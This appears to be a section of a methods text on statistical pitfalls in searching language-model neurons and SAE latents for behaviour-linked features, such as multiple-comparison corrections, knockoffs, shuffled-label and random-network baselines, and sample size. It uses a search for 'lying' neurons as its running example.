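With five examples per class, an exact rank or permutation test on one neuron can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or 0.0079, which is the probability of perfect separation by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 100,000 neurons requires a p-value of 0.0000005 or less, so no neuron could pass, even one whose activation was a thousand times higher on every lie.

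The smallest possible p-value with n examples per class is 2/C(2n, n). This is 0.00000074 for 12 per class and 0.00000019 for 13, so at least 13 per class are needed for any neuron to pass. With 13, only neurons that separate the classes perfectly would pass, and a neuron with a true d of 0.8 almost never separates them perfectly.

Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't avoid the limit, but it relaxes it when many neurons tie for the best score. At q = 0.1 with five per class, the procedure would accept the perfectly separating neurons if there were at least 7,937 of them, ten times as many as chance produces. With 10 per class, 11 would be enough. (A permutation test on the highest score in the whole search has no such trouble, because it doesn't divide by the number of neurons.)

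With five examples per class, a t-test can give arbitrarily small p-values. A neuron needs an observed d of about 9.2 to reach 0.0000005, and the exact test would give the same neuron a p-value about 16,000 times larger. The difference comes entirely from the t-test's assumption that activations follow a normal distribution far into the tails, which ten examples are too few to check.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, measured how inaccurate small p-values can be for another test, the standard test of a coefficient in a logistic regression. In their simulations of 500 observations of 200 variables, p-values below 0.05 came up for a null variable 17 to 19% of the time, three to four times too often. P-values below 0.001 came up 15 to 23 times too often. A correction for 100,000 neurons relies on p-values thousands of times smaller than 0.001.

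Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, met a similar limit when they searched 2,304 neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that respond to a single medical diagnosis. They calculated two p-values for each pair of a neuron and a diagnosis, and applied a Bonferroni correction over all the pairs. One p-value was the share of neurons that scored at least as high on the diagnosis. It can't be less than 1/2,304, so it could never be significant after the correction, and significance depended on the other p-value, which measured how selective the neuron was. The best pairs for the four prediction tasks had corrected p-values of 0.0000021, 0.0057, 0.89 and 1. The first two would still be significant if multiplied by four to allow for the four tasks. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their calculation assumes scores are independent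 across neurons and diagnoses, which won't hold in a real network.

### Discarding neurons before testing

Testing fewer neurons makes any of these corrections less severe. In the running example with 50 examples per class, a researcher using Bonferroni finds about 10 of the 100 real neurons. Suppose the researcher first discards 90,000 neurons by a rule that ignores the labels and happens to keep 90 of the real ones. Applying Bonferroni to the remaining 10,000 would then find about 20. If the rule kept only 45 real neurons, the researcher would still find about 10, the same as without discarding any.

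Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, tried this on 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. Removing the genes that varied least across all the patients increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%, while removing half the genes at random roughly halved the number. Removing genes with low average activity helped slightly at first, but reduced the number of discoveries once the filter removed more than a quarter of the genes. For neurons, too, it's hard to know in advance which label-blind filter will help.

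Bonferroni loses its guarantee if neurons are first discarded for having a small apparent effect and only the rest are counted as tests. If a researcher with 20 examples per class keeps the 1,000 neurons with the largest absolute d and corrects for 1,000 tests, the threshold is p < 0.00005. About five of the 99,900 null neurons have a p-value that small, and all five survive the filter because their absolute d is among the largest. The researcher believes that there is at most a 5% chance of any false positive, but the true chance is over 99%. *Filtering, FDR and power* states more generally that the correction is biased unless the filter removes null genes with equal probability at every p-value.

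Ignoring the labels is usually enough to meet this condition, but not always. Bourgon and colleagues give an example in which a researcher sorts the samples into two clusters without using the labels, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and then tests those genes between the real classes. If the classes differ strongly, the clusters will nearly match them, so filtering on the clusters is nearly the same as filtering on the labels. Someone searching for lying neurons could make the same mistake by clustering a model's answers by their activations and keeping the neurons that differ most between the clusters.

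A label-blind filter avoids this problem if it scores each neuron using only that neuron's own activations, such as by their overall mean or variance. Bourgon and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, these two filters don't affect the p-values of null genes in an ordinary t-test. The same is true of a rank test for other distributions, including the mostly zero activations of SAE latents.

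### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar searched for sentiment latents in Pythia-70M with a newer method, Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues designed to limit the FDR without p-values. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy, its knockoff, which has the same relationships with the other latents but is made without looking at the labels. A latent that predicts the labels much better than its knockoff does probably carries real information about them.

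Starting with the 512 latents that passed the activity filter, Enkhbayar took these steps:

1. Estimate the means of the 512 latents and the covariances between them.
2. Draw 512 knockoffs from a normal distribution with matching means and covariances.
3. Train one logistic regression to predict positive or negative sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes most weights to or near zero.
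4. For each latent, calculate W, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the latents with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a null latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the latent's W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many null latents are above t. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. At this q, the formula also means that any selection must include at least 10 latents, so the method can't support a claim about a single one.

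The guarantee requires independent examples and knockoffs drawn from the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the normal distribution is a stand-in for the true one, but also claims in the paper to make no assumption of normality. The normal distribution fits some latents poorly. One of the three latents with the highest W was active on only 5% of sentences. Its knockoff, drawn from a normal distribution, would be non-zero on almost every sentence and often negative, so the latent and its knockoff are far from interchangeable.

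*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that such errors can raise the FDR to at most about e^ε times its target, where ε measures how far the assumed distribution of a feature, given the others, is from the true one. This is reassuring when ε is small. But a normal distribution gives zero probability to any exact value, including the zero that a sparse latent takes on most sentences, so for these latents ε is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The actual FDR may still be close to 10%, and Candès and colleagues report some encouraging simulations with estimated distributions, but someone would have to test this for sparse latents, for instance by running the whole procedure on shuffled labels.

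Enkhbayar interprets the results too generously in several places. He reports that the selected latents have an average W 5.40 times the average absolute W of the rejected ones, with a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the two groups, and treats both figures as evidence that the selected latents are real. But both are calculated from W, which was also used to select the latents, and sorting any set of numbers and splitting it in two produces a gap. Selecting the top 129 of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2 and a d, calculated in the same way, of about 2.7. The asymmetry of W is much better evidence, with 129 latents above the threshold and at most 11 below its negative, provided that the poor fit of the knockoffs didn't cause it.

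The paper's accuracy of 77.4% doesn't validate the result either, because it was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier. The paper describes the classifier in one place as using only the selected latents and in another as using all 512 latents plus their knockoffs. The number of columns matters because a least-squares classifier trained on 4,096 sentences would get about 72% of them right with 1,024 columns of pure noise, and about 57% with 129. The penalty in Enkhbayar's classifier would reduce both figures. Accuracy on new sentences would have shown whether the classifier had learned more than noise.

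Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents represent noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a method that limits false discoveries can still miss many real ones. Candès and colleagues warn that this way of building knockoffs, which makes every latent equally correlated with its copy, has very low power when there are many variables, because each copy is almost identical to its original.

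The knockoff method also defines "null" differently from the rest of this subject. A latent is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other latents are known. If two latents respond to the word "awful" and always have the same activation, each is redundant given the other, so both are null even though they discriminate well between good and bad reviews.

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so even perfect knockoffs would not guarantee that limit for these 129.

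### Errors that no correction repairs

A multiple-comparisons correction changes which neurons a study reports but does not adjust their estimated effect sizes, so selection still tends to inflate the estimates for neurons that pass (the winner's curse). The correction also assumes the p-values are valid, so if they are wrong, the corrected result is wrong too.

Dependent examples are a common reason for a correction to fail. Suppose a researcher has 20 independent lies and 20 independent honest answers, and turns each into five near-identical paraphrases to get 100 examples per class. The t-test treats the 100 in each class as independent, which more than doubles every t-statistic. Nearly 3,000 of the 99,900 null neurons would then pass a Bonferroni correction meant to limit the chance of even one passing to 5%.

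Confounded labels cause a different kind of error. If the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest statements, a neuron that tracks length isn't a false positive in the statistical sense, because its activation differs between the two classes. At a false discovery rate of 10%, it is therefore among the 90% of selected neurons that count as true discoveries.

Unreported searches are a problem because every correction depends on the number of tests. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the researcher knows all the hypotheses in advance. A researcher who tried 24 versions of the search and kept a record could apply a Bonferroni correction for 2.4 million tests instead of 100,000. With 100 examples per class, this would still find about 43 of the 100 real neurons, compared with 67 for a single search. Without a record, neither the researcher nor the reader knows how many tests to correct for.

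## Comparing the result with shuffled labels and randomised networks

To see how well the top neurons can score by chance, a researcher can also repeat the whole search where the effect can't exist. They can shuffle the labels, so that "lie" and "honest" are unrelated to the examples, or run the same search on a network with random weights.

### A permutation test of the best score

Westfall and Young described the standard shuffled-label method in 1993. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, it works like this:

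1. Score every neuron using the true labels, for example by the absolute value of d, and note the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the 40 labels at random, keeping 20 of each.
3. Score every neuron again using the shuffled labels, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled maxima that are at least T) / (B + 1).

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the model processes each example only once, and a thousand shuffles take little compute. If no neuron has any relation to the behaviour, the true labelling is one more random labelling, and T is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 maxima. That is why the formula adds 1 to both counts. Without the extra 1s, p could be zero even when every neuron is null, and *Multiple testing* (2026) includes an exercise on why such a p-value isn't valid. The smallest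 possible p is 1/(B + 1), or 0.001 with 999 shuffles.

The researcher can also use the shuffled maxima to test any single neuron, by putting that neuron's score in place of T. The resulting p-value already accounts for the whole search, because a search contains a false positive exactly when its highest-scoring null neuron passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. A threshold that only 5% of shuffled maxima exceed therefore limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Ideally the researcher would take the maximum over the null neurons alone, but nobody knows which they are, as *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* points out for a similar search. Taking it over all the neurons can only raise the threshold, so the error rate stays within 5%.

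The test also accounts for correlation between neurons without having to measure it. Shuffling moves labels between examples but leaves each example's 100,000 activations together, so correlated neurons stay correlated in every shuffle. With 20 examples per class, the threshold is about d = 1.9 if the neurons are independent, the same as Bonferroni's. If they are instead 100 groups of 1,000 exact copies, the threshold falls to about 1.2, while Bonferroni's stays at 1.9. A group with a true effect of 0.8 would then have about a 13% chance of passing, compared with 0.2% under Bonferroni.

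The shuffled-label test also does not assume that activations follow a normal distribution. If SAE latents with many zeros tend to produce extreme t-values, they also produce them under shuffled labels, which raises the threshold accordingly.

Comparing the result with shuffled labels can't make up for a tiny sample. With five examples per class and AUROC as the score, practically every shuffle contains a neuron that separates the classes perfectly by chance, so p is 1 whatever the search found. With 10 per class, about two-thirds of shuffles contain one if the neurons are independent. A perfect neuron would have a p-value below 0.05 only with at least 13 per class, where p would be about 0.02.

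A low p-value for T supports the claim that some neuron in the model discriminates. Claims about particular neurons also require subset pivotality, which means that the scores of neurons that don't discriminate have the same joint distribution whether or not other neurons do. A search that scores each neuron from its own activations normally satisfies this condition. *GLOW* (2026), a method for locating effects in sets of images, doesn't always satisfy it, because it builds the regions it tests from the data, and a strong effect changes which regions it builds. Merging similar neurons into groups before testing them could cause the same problem.

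The shuffled-label test doesn't correct the effect size of the best result, which is still inflated by selection. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, searches 1,089 locations in the model and compares the best score with the highest score from each shuffle to test whether it could be due to chance. To avoid the inflation, it takes its headline figures from prompts or groups that weren't used to choose the location.

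### A search of SAE latents with 200 shuffles

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a test of this kind to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They collected 100 answers to each of 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. About 82% of the introspective answers contained words from a small philosophical vocabulary. To find the latents behind this pattern, they averaged the activations of about 32,000 latents over each answer and compared 1,633 philosophical answers with 1,994 practical ones.

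The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. The team divided the answers at random into groups of the original sizes 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, just under 0.005. The shuffles treated the answers as independent, although they came from only 40 prompts. This could have made the shuffled maxima up to about ten times too small, but 31.55 is 22 times their average.

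The team ranked the latents by a standardised score but used the raw difference for the permutation test. The score was each latent's difference minus the mean difference across all latents, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Under shuffled labels, nearly every difference shrinks towards zero, and so does that standard deviation. Dividing by it scales the noise back up, and the best latent in a shuffle had a more extreme score than the best one under the true labels. Cohen's d and t avoid this problem because they divide by one neuron's spread across examples, which shuffling hardly changes.

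The raw difference has a drawback too, because latents with large activations produce large differences, and a few of them can set the threshold for all the rest. *GLOW* deals with a similar problem in images, where raw scores aren't comparable between regions of different sizes, by adjusting the scores before taking the maximum.

Latent 32,345, which had the difference of 31.55, ranked 15th in the study, while the top-ranked latent, number 29,108, had a difference of 11.87. The ranking also used a second comparison, between the philosophical answers and the 367 introspective answers without philosophical words, and latent 32,345 must have done less well on that. The test is still valid because it compares one maximum with other maxima. But the p-value of 1/201 applies to the search, or to latent 32,345, and a reader could easily misapply it to latent 29,108, which the paper goes on to discuss.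 Latent 29,108 is also well above the usual range of shuffled maxima, though by a margin small enough that the shared prompts might matter. The better evidence for it is causal, since suppressing it reduced the share of answers with philosophical words from 93% to 9% on three introspective questions.

### Shuffling too late

A permutation test accounts only for the steps that the researcher repeats in every shuffle. The most common mistake is to choose the neurons using the true labels, then shuffle the labels and rescore only those neurons.

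Suppose all 100,000 neurons are null and the best has d = 1.61, which is typical with 20 examples per class. If the researcher shuffles the labels 1,000 times and rescores only that neuron, it will almost certainly never reach 1.61 again, because it would do so about once in 100,000 shuffles. This gives p = 0.001. If the researcher instead searches all 100,000 neurons in each shuffle, about 63% of the shuffles will contain a neuron at least as good, so p is about 0.63.

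Every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer, token and number of neurons to keep, has to be repeated for each shuffle of the labels. A researcher who tried 24 versions of the search and kept a record can account for them in the same way, by running all 24 on each shuffle, putting the scores on a common scale and keeping the best result.

Researchers sometimes leave a step out of the shuffled analysis to save computing time. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language models to predict brain activity and retrained its predictors on 1,000 sets of shuffled responses, but kept a tuning value chosen on the real responses. This gives the real analysis an advantage, though probably a small one, because choosing a single setting creates far fewer opportunities for a chance result than choosing among 100,000 neurons.

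Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, report both kinds of shuffle, and the difference is large. They looked for a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of all the activations in a layer) that tracks the social scale of the role the model is playing. They used 75 roles at five levels, from individuals (such as a worried parent) to nations and international bodies (such as the president of the World Bank). To get this direction, they averaged the model's activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of the two lowest levels from the mean of the two highest. The roles' positions along it had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

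Some of that correlation is built in, because 60 of the 75 roles helped define the axis. When the team kept the axis fixed and shuffled the levels, none of 20,000 shuffles matched the observed correlation in either model (p = 0.00005). When they rebuilt the axis from the shuffled levels each time, about 13% of shuffles for Qwen and 7% for Llama produced a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.13 and 0.07). Two other ways of rebuilding the axis gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

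The models may still represent social scale despite this result. Each role has thousands of activation values and there are only 75 roles, so almost any labels will produce a high correlation, and a real effect is hard to distinguish. The axis also lies very close to the direction along which the roles vary most, which the team calculated without using the levels. This closeness held up better than the correlation, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.003 even when the team rebuilt the axis in each shuffle. The team also built axes from seven subject areas and tested them on an eighth, where the average rank correlation was at least 0.89. But the descriptions in all eight areas followed the same templates, with phrases such as "one national authority", so shared wording could account for some of this success.

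Repeating the selection is harder when it has several stages, but it is possible. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M for the attention heads that make its preference between two answer words depend on how often two symbols appear in the prompt. Their procedure ranks all 384 heads, shortlists 192, tests these one at a time to reduce them to 48, and then builds a set of up to 12 by adding the head that helps most at each step.

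The prompts came in matched pairs, one with a high count of a symbol and one with a low count. For each of 99 trials, the team swapped the two labels within each pair with probability one half and reran the entire procedure, from the first ranking to the final set of neurons. None of the 99 resulting sets affected the model's preference as much as the set found with the real labels, which gives p = 0.01, the lowest value that 99 trials allow. The true probability of an effect this strong under random labels could be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

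The team could apply this test to only one of the four symbol orderings. In the other three, the counts determined the prompts, so repeated runs added rows to the data but no new pairs to swap.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues tested their task on a dead salmon before they scanned people. They put the salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Using a standard analysis with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels, they found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, even at a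 lenient level of 25%.

Bennett and colleagues used the salmon scan to make a point about ordinary practice. In the five journals they checked for 2008, 347 of 490 fMRI studies had corrected for multiple comparisons and about 29% had not. They also distinguished the multiple comparisons problem from circular analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) applies the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for a case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Its main demonstration uses BERT, an early transformer that represents text but doesn't write it, with random weights instead of trained ones. In this test, 300 sentences from film reviews were run through the network, and the activations were averaged over each sentence. The main directions of variation in each layer were then correlated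 with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing in cross-validation.

The correlations are like the active voxels in the fish. The paper deliberately reports them without correction for multiple comparisons, and none is expected to survive it. The probe's accuracy probably has a different source. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and averaging these patterns over a sentence preserves traces of the words. Reviews containing "awful" therefore differ systematically from those containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Correction would not remove this result, because the association is real, but it would be false to conclude that the network has learned about sentiment.

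To catch such cases, the paper proposes a test that replaces the network's weights with random ones B times, instead of shuffling the labels, and reruns the whole analysis on each random network. As in the permutation test, p is (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1). The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks.

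| Task | Trained model | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | All | Final layers |

The most striking result is for sentiment. If the paper used the usual 5% level, then in every layer at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage grew in the later layers and might become significant with more than the 1,000 sentences used. The paper similarly warns that the layers that failed the comparison for parts of speech do contain that information, but much of it was already available from the words themselves.

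### What each comparison tests

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the examples and the behaviour. If the result with the real labels beats the shuffled ones, the activations carry some information about the behaviour, wherever it comes from. Randomising the weights keeps the examples and labels but removes what the model learned. If the trained network beats the random ones, training added information that the words alone don't provide.

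Suppose a researcher collects lies by telling the model to be "dishonest" and honest answers by telling it to be "honest". Among 100,000 neurons with random weights, some will respond strongly to one of those words and separate the lies from the honest answers almost perfectly. The best neuron in the trained model would easily pass the shuffled-label test but might do no better than the best neuron in a random network.

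Failing the second test matters less to a developer who only wants to flag a certain kind of answer. The developer can use a neuron that reacts to the wording of those answers, as long as the wording stays the same. But anyone who claims that the model has a mechanism for lying needs to show that training produced that mechanism.

Randomised networks are awkward to use in a search for neurons. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so it can't lie, and the researcher has to give it answers that the trained model wrote. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 also has no counterpart in a random network, so the researcher can compare the best score, or the number of neurons above a cut-off, but can't get a p-value for that neuron as they could from the maximum scores under shuffled labels. For SAE latents, each random network would need its own SAE. According to the paper, as few as 20 random networks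 can give a p-value below 0.05, but training 20 SAEs is still a lot of work.

How much of the network to randomise depends on the claim. In the test on place names, the paper kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude on their own, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. Comparing the trained model with these networks shows what its later layers add. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the comparison would have attributed geographic information to the later layers that was already in the input.

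The paper also lists an option that takes less compute, which is to apply a random rotation to a trained layer's activations. The rotation mixes all the neurons but loses no information, so an unpenalised linear probe does as well as before. If the best single coordinate after rotation separates lies from honest answers as well as the best original neuron did, then individual neurons in that layer are no better than random directions for telling the two apart.

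### Objections to the dead salmon argument

The paper addresses five alternative views. One is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on probe complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is a fair description of past fixes, but it doesn't show that researchers need the paper's general framework as well as the individual fixes.

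A more practical objection is that an explanation should be judged by its usefulness, so if a lie detector works, it hardly matters what a random network would have done. The paper takes a similarly pragmatic view but replies that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it has no baseline and no measure of uncertainty. I think a lie detector that works on new kinds of lies doesn't need to beat a random network, but its developer still has to show that its accuracy isn't due to chance.

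Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that the job is to find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that the evidence must single out that algorithm, and often can't. In its smallest example, two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" fit equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple, and no number of shuffles or random networks would show that both units are connected to the output. Setting each unit to 1 while the input is 0 shows this, because the output changes in both cases.

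The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. A ranked list of neurons qualifies if the researcher publishes it as a set of hypotheses to test, without p-values or effect sizes that readers will take for findings.

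## How many independent examples a search needs

In every calculation so far, n is the number of independent examples in each class. A dataset can have far fewer independent examples than rows, so a researcher planning a search should decide what counts as one example before deciding how many to collect.

### What counts as one example

Two examples from the same class are independent if a neuron's activation on one gives no information about its activation on the other. Tokens from one response are not independent, and neither are several responses to one prompt, paraphrases of one template or overlapping chunks of one document. Cutting a 1,000-token document into 200-token chunks that start every 50 tokens gives 17 chunks, and consecutive chunks share three-quarters of their tokens. At most five of the chunks can be chosen without overlap, and even those would share an author and a subject.

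A demonstration with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, shows how closely tokens from the same response resemble each other. The model answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which gave activations from one layer for more than 10,000 tokens. A logistic regression classifier used these activations to identify which response each token came from. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, it was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The researcher found 90% suspiciously high, but a different kind of classifier still reached 65%.

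Suppose the task had been to predict from each token whether the model's final answer was correct. If tokens from every response appeared in both the training and test folds, the classifier could identify which response a test token came from and output the label it had learned for that response. It would then score well without detecting anything related to correctness.

The right unit to count also depends on the claim. If a researcher makes 200 prompts from eight templates, the prompts are a reasonable sample of what those templates produce, but a claim about lying in general has a sample of only eight, because the templates are the independent examples.

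### Effective sample size

Dependent examples are usually worth something, just less than independent ones. Suppose a class has n examples in groups of k, and a neuron's activations on two examples from the same group have a correlation of ρ. If the variance of a single activation is σ², the variance of the average over all n is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Independent examples would give σ²/n, so the grouped examples are worth

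effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For example, a researcher might collect five lies in response to each of 20 prompts, or 100 in all. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33 independent lies. They would be worth 100 if ρ were 0 and 20 if ρ were 1. With ρ at 0.5, collecting 50 lies per prompt would raise the total to 1,000 but the effective sample size only to 39. Collecting even more lies from these prompts can't raise the effective sample size above 40, which is the number of prompts divided by ρ.

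Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on three tests of language models. Two have several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, has the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. Miller calculated the standard error of a model's score in the usual way, then again allowing for the groups. The square of the ratio of the second standard error to the first is the factor by which grouping reduces the effective sample size.

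| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

For MGSM this implies a ρ of about 0.28. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item. In Miller's data, the difference came from different questions about the same passage, so examples don't have to look alike to be dependent.

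Repeating the same question has limits too. Miller considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Unlimited answers per question therefore reduce the variance no more than asking three times as many questions once each.

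The value of ρ also varies between neurons. A neuron that responds to the subject of the prompt has nearly the same activation on all five answers, while one that responds to punctuation may not. If each prompt supplies only lies or only honest answers, a t-test that ignores the groups inflates the typical size of a null neuron's t by √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With five answers per prompt, this factor is 2.1 for a null neuron with ρ = 0.9 and 1.2 for one with ρ = 0.1. The top of the ranking will therefore tend to fill with neurons that respond to the subjects of the prompts.

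### Splitting, averaging and shuffling by group

The simplest remedy is to average each neuron's activations over all the answers to a prompt, then run an ordinary t-test with one number per prompt. In the example above, this test would correctly use n = 20. When every prompt has the same number of answers, averaging leaves the difference between the class means unchanged.

If the researcher keeps the separate answers, every split has to keep each group entirely on one side. This makes the test of a classifier fair, but during training the classifier can still learn to recognise individual responses, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Extra tokens from the same responses can even make the classifier worse, and keeping one token per response may work better.

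Shuffling follows the same rule. If each prompt supplies only one class, the researcher shuffles the labels between prompts, so that all the answers to a prompt keep the same label. If each prompt supplies both lies and honest answers, the researcher shuffles within prompts. In shuffles between prompts, the number of prompts limits the evidence. With five prompts per class, a test of one neuron can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.008, even with a thousand answers to each prompt.

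### The sample size for detecting a neuron

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. In the running example, the t of a neuron with a true effect of d scatters around d√(n/2) with a standard deviation of about 1. The neuron passes if its t exceeds a critical value c. For it to pass 80% of the time, the centre of its distribution has to be 0.84 above c, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting d√(n/2) = c + 0.84 and solving for n gives

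n per class = 2(c + 0.84)² / d².

For a two-sided 5% test of one neuron chosen in advance, c is 1.96. For a Bonferroni correction over m neurons, c is the point with 0.05/(2m) of the normal distribution above it, which is 5.03 for 100,000 neurons. The last column of the table uses the t distribution instead, to allow for error in the estimated standard deviation.

| True effect (d) | One neuron named in advance | Search of 100,000, by the formula | Search of 100,000, by the t distribution |
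|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 69 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 108 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 276 | 282 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,722 | 1,728 |

In each search, the formula underestimates the number of examples needed per class by about six or seven. That hardly matters when the answer is 1,722, but it matters a lot for very strong effects. For d = 2, the formula gives 18 per class, but the search needs about 24.

Neither version is accurate for sparse SAE latents, because a latent active on 5% of examples would be active on only about four out of 76. A researcher can check the power for such latents by simulation, adding an effect of the intended size to real activations.

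### Number of neurons and size of effect

A search of 100,000 neurons needs only about 4.4 times as many examples as a test of one neuron, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so fast. The share of null scores above c shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−c²/2), so making that share ten times smaller adds only about 4.6 to c². The required n depends on (c + 0.84)², so it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

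Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, calculated how much more data genetic studies need as the number of tests grows. At 80% power, a study needs 70% more data for ten tests than for one, but only 13% more for ten million than for one million. As a rule of thumb, m tests require 1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(m) times the sample size of a single test, whatever the effect size.

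Correcting for 24 versions of a search instead of one therefore takes only about 20% more examples. But n is proportional to 1/d², so halving d quadruples n. If a search is for neurons with d = 0.5, making it ten times larger takes about 41 more examples per class, while looking for neurons with d = 0.25 instead takes more than 800 more.

The effect size is also what the researcher knows least about. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* notes that researchers usually take it from earlier reports, where selection inflates it. In the running example, real neurons that pass p < 0.001 with 20 examples per class have an average apparent d of 1.33. A researcher who used that figure to plan a new search, aiming for each real neuron to have an 80% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold, would collect about 46 examples per class. Since the true effect is 0.8, the actual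 chance would be about 7%.

An estimate from held-out data is a better basis for planning. If there isn't one, the researcher can choose the smallest effect worth finding. For a developer who wants a single neuron to flag lies, d = 0.2 is probably too weak, since a lie would activate the neuron more than an honest statement in only 56% of pairs. That developer has no reason to collect the 1,700 examples per class needed to detect an effect that small.

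### From some real neurons to a stable list

At 80% power, a search finds 80 of the 100 real neurons on average. If the neurons are independent, an 80% chance of finding at least one takes only about 32 examples per class. With so few examples, however, the winner's curse would be severe, because a neuron would need an observed d of at least 1.4 to pass. An 80% chance of finding all 100 takes about 200 examples per class.

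A real neuron is less likely to pass two independent searches than one. If its chance of passing one search is 80%, its chance of passing both is 0.8², or 64%. With 114 examples per class, two searches would each find about 80 of 100 real neurons and share about 64. With 50 per class, they would each find about 10 and share about one.

The order of the neurons is even less stable. With 200 examples per class, two searches would find practically the same 100 neurons, but all 100 have the same true effect, so their ranking depends only on noise. The two top-ten lists would share one neuron on average. More data would never make the lists agree, because the neurons have no true order.

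Effects in real data usually vary. Suppose instead that the true values of d across 100,000 neurons follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that two researchers each list the 1,000 neurons with the largest absolute d. With 50 examples per class, their lists would share about 10% of their neurons. The researchers would need about 430 examples per class to share half and about 3,300 to share 80%. They would need so many because thousands of neurons lie close to the cut-off, and small errors can move them across it.

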